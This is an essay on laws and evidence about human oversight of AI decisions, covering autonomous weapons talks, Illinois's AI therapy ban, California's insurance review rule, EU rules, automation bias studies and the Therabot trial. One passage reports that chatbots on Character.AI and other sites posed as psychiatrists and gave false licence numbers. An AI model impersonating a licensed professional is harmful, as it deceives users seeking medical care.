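### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

Its members met for a review conference from 16 November 2026. Travers (2026) wrote beforehand, in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, that they would have a text that could become the basis of an agreement. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference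 agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

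Campaigners complain that armies are fielding these weapons faster than diplomats are drafting rules, and that is hard to dispute. The 98 states could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty led most of the world to give up the mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be weak in a similar way if the main military powers stayed out, but one they accept may allow nearly everything they already plan to build.

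## Therapy, medical coverage and other civilian decisions reserved for people

While diplomats argue over autonomous weapons, several American states have already restricted AI in therapy, insurance and employment. People can often get wrong decisions in these areas corrected later, so irreversibility is a weaker reason for restricting AI here than in nuclear launch decisions. Illinois has barred AI from therapy itself since August 2025. Since January 2025, California has let health insurers use AI to assess treatment requests, but only a clinician can refuse one as medically unnecessary.

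| | Illinois, therapy | California, medical coverage |
|---|---|---|
| What AI may do | Scheduling, billing, records, and drafting plans that a therapist approves | Analyse requests and recommend a decision |
| What AI may not do | Hold therapeutic conversations, make independent treatment decisions, detect emotions | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Who must decide | A licensed therapist | A physician or other clinician competent in the medical issue |
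| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | An amount the regulator sets for each failure |

### How Illinois separates therapy from everything else

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* binds companies as well as therapists. A company may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban on therapeutic conversation extends to offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. A clinic's chatbot may remind clients of their appointments, but if a client replies that they are too depressed to come and the chatbot comforts them, the therapist has probably broken the law.

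Therapists may not use AI to detect emotions or mental states, even if they check the results, which could rule out software that warns of suicide risk. New York took almost the opposite approach with companion chatbots, requiring them to detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to a crisis hotline (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*).

Illinois therapists who want AI to transcribe a session must tell the client in writing what the tool is for and get specific consent. A line in the general terms of use does not count. But the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Travis Gilly argues the consent rule therefore covers a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist. Gilly also cites evidence that consent to AI note-taking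 falls from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients learn what the tool is, where the audio goes and which companies are involved.

The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a product's legal status depends partly on how its maker describes it. The company Earkick used to call its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and now calls it a "chatbot for self care", Newsday reported, but a lonely user may have much the same conversation with it under either name.

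### How California divides the work

SB 1120 concerns utilisation review, in which an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary and so whether to pay for it. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) forbids AI to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. It does not mention approving care, so an insurer could argue that software may approve requests by itself. But the bill's next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which makes that argument less certain.

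An asymmetry of this kind would make sense. The insurer has every reason to find scans that software wrongly approved, because they lose it money, but wrongful refusals save it money while the patient suffers.

The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A written refusal to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. Insurers normally have five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. The software may not base its decision only on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. It also covers only decisions about medical necessity, so these limits do not stop software from rejecting a claim because the policy excludes the treatment.

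### Enforcement by late 2026

There is little public evidence of what either law has achieved. The Illinois regulator can investigate suspected violations, but Lopopolo's July 2026 comparison of state laws mentions no fine under the Act. Even so, Newsday reported that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. The ban can therefore remove a product, but this doesn't show whether its former users are better off.

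Insurers in California denied about a quarter of health claims in the year before SB 1120 took effect, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). There seems to be no published study of how the law has changed that rate. A drop would be hard to attribute to the law, since public anger at insurers was also growing. It would be more useful to know how often clinicians reject the AI software's advice, but SB 1120 does not require insurers to publish that figure.

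Other states have copied Illinois's approach more than California's. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada. But the bans vary in scope. Lopopolo describes a Tennessee law that stops chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, which is much narrower than keeping them out of therapy.

California's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill similar to the Illinois design, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" the same day, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California thus still allows the software but requires a person to be involved.

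Some of the most visible enforcement has used much older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, for practising medicine without a licence. One character had told a state investigator it was a psychiatrist and given an invalid licence number. A month later, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reported that characters on five other sites had also given false licence numbers. By October Character.AI was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of its users' private conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

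Lopopolo concludes that existing laws may be the fastest way to hold such companies to account. That is plausible for fake credentials, which are easy to prove, but less so for terrible advice from a chatbot that is labeled as software.

### Europe's general rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits.

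A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying somebody to click "confirm", but European courts have resisted this. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank formally decides. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court considered Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

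Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

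None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). So there is no evidence yet of how well Article 14 works, and Europeans depend mainly on the GDPR until the duties apply.

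### Why a person should decide

The usual accountability argument for reserving these decisions for people is that somebody must answer for a harmful one. A therapist can lose their licence for giving dangerous advice, a penalty that can't be applied to software. But a law could hold the company liable for whatever its software does, so the argument does not quite prove that a person must make each decision. Even so, a patient who sued would often have to show that the company was at fault, which is difficult when the same chatbot gave thousands of other people a sensible answer. It is easier to question a named clinician who has to justify one refusal.

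Contestability means that the person affected can challenge a decision and get a proper answer. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed badly at this. From 2015 the government used software that compared welfare payments with annual tax records by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would have been counted as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when out of work, and so would have appeared to have claimed too much.

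People then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. Robodebt did not involve modern AI. The calculation was simple enough for any welfare officer to see the mistake, but the government had largely removed officers from the process.

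The remaining reason is that people may not notice an error. A patient who hears that a scan is unnecessary usually cannot tell whether the insurer is right. Even those who suspect a mistake seldom act. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), by the health research organisation KFF, found that customers of one large group of American insurers appealed against fewer than 1% of denied claims. The insurers reversed 44% of the denials that customers did appeal. Those cases were probably stronger than average, but some of the denials that nobody appealed must have been wrong too. A right to human review on request, as in the GDPR, does little for people who never ask. This favours California's rule, which requires a clinician to review a refusal before the insurer sends it.

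### The Therabot trial and people without a therapist

If chatbots can help people with depression or anxiety, the Illinois law could keep some people from getting that help. The best early evidence comes from Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. According to an Associated Press report reproduced by C4TBH, the team's study is the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment.

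*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The table shows the average drop in symptom scores after four weeks. Each row uses a different scale, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

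| Symptoms | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Generalised anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Eating-disorder concerns | 9.8 | 1.7 |

The differences were still there after eight weeks. They ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological treatment. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a therapist.

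The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so hope and attention may explain part of the improvement. With 106 Therabot users, the trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%, by the rule of three.

Staff also monitored the conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice. So the trial tested a chatbot under human supervision. At the same rate, a million users would need about 264,000 interventions, and a company trying to make money from a cheap app might not pay for them.

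A waiting list is a poor comparison for judging whether chatbots can replace therapists, but the right one for people who have no therapist. The Dartmouth team estimates that the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who sees 25 clients a week, for twelve weeks each, treats roughly 100 a year. Training more therapists would help, but it would take a long time to narrow that gap.

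WDBO's *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* cites estimates that one in eight teenagers and young adults already ask chatbots for mental health advice. If Illinois drives out specialised apps, some users will turn to general chatbots, which have had their own problems with people in crisis. Others may see a doctor or talk to a friend. Nobody has measured which response is more common.

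The Illinois Act would not allow a clinic to offer Therabot even with the supervision used in the trial, because the chatbot talks directly to clients. The Act's weakest point is that it has no procedure for approving a chatbot after good trials, as there is for new drugs. It was reasonable in 2025 to ban the marketing of untested products as therapy, but the ban will stay the same however good the evidence becomes. The state regulator has also described protecting therapists' jobs as one of the law's benefits, which gives the profession a reason to defend the ban even if chatbots turn out to be safe.

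Utah may offer a middle way. Lopopolo reports that the state lets mental health chatbots operate if they identify themselves as AI and protect users' data. A company that files a thorough safety policy with the state gains protection against claims that it practised therapy without a licence. A written policy is much weaker evidence of safety than a trial of the chatbot, though, and Utah could ask for both.

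### Whether a required human protects anyone

California's approach works only if the clinician sometimes catches the software's mistakes. Insurers had doctors sign refusals long before SB 1120. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

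That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna objected that the software handled routine claims and that patients had already received the care. Still, nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a similar practice would almost certainly violate SB 1120, though the regulator could only enforce the law if it found out.

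Even people who take their time tend to follow a machine. In an early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to alert them to the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

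Expertise helps, but not enough. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
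| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Training people to use AI may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had none. The patients were invented, and doctors may take more care with real ones, but real clinics are also busier.

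*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles. Compared with people working alone, those who could consult an AI scored 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results but did not remove the effect.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight they require. An oversight rule may then be worse than useless, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. That person also takes the blame for failures, instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built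 it. The name and telephone number on a Californian refusal could have this effect if the clinician had 200 others to review that day.

Before agencies use an algorithm, Green would require them to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in experiments. He would then give the public a chance to reject it. This is a good standard, but applying it to every software update would be slow. Dropping the human requirement in the meantime would not improve insurers' software.

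There is also evidence that people can catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had almost nothing except the computer's display.

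### What makes a review more than a signature

Reviewers need enough time to read the case and information that does not come from the software. One way to provide both is to have the clinician record a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. This takes longer and reduces the savings that made the software attractive. An insurer could limit the extra time by requiring this step only for refusals, or for a random sample of them.

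They also need the authority to disagree without being punished. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients’ rehab care* that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted patients' rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage. That may be formally true, but an employee with such a target is hardly free to ignore the guide. California's new labour laws address part of this problem. They limit how technology can override or dismiss workers, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

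Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, and a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors should regularly work without the software to stay in practice.

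An organisation can check whether its reviewers are doing anything by measuring how often they disagree with the software. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 10,000 refusals and 500 of them are wrong. If clinicians overturn only 50, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors. A high rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the review is good either, because if they overturn 2,000, at least 1,500 of those refusals were correct.

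The insurer usually doesn't know how many refusals are wrong, so it needs some cases with known answers. It could mix in 100 refusals that a panel of specialists has already judged mistaken, and withdraw them before they reach a patient. If the clinicians catch 60, they probably catch about 60% of similar real errors, give or take 10 percentage points. Between 150 and 250 of the 500 wrong refusals would then go out. Airport security services already test their staff similarly, by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. Staff who know that any bag may be a test also have a reason to look at every one. California's regulators could ask for such results when they inspect an insurer's software, although SB 1120 does not mention them.
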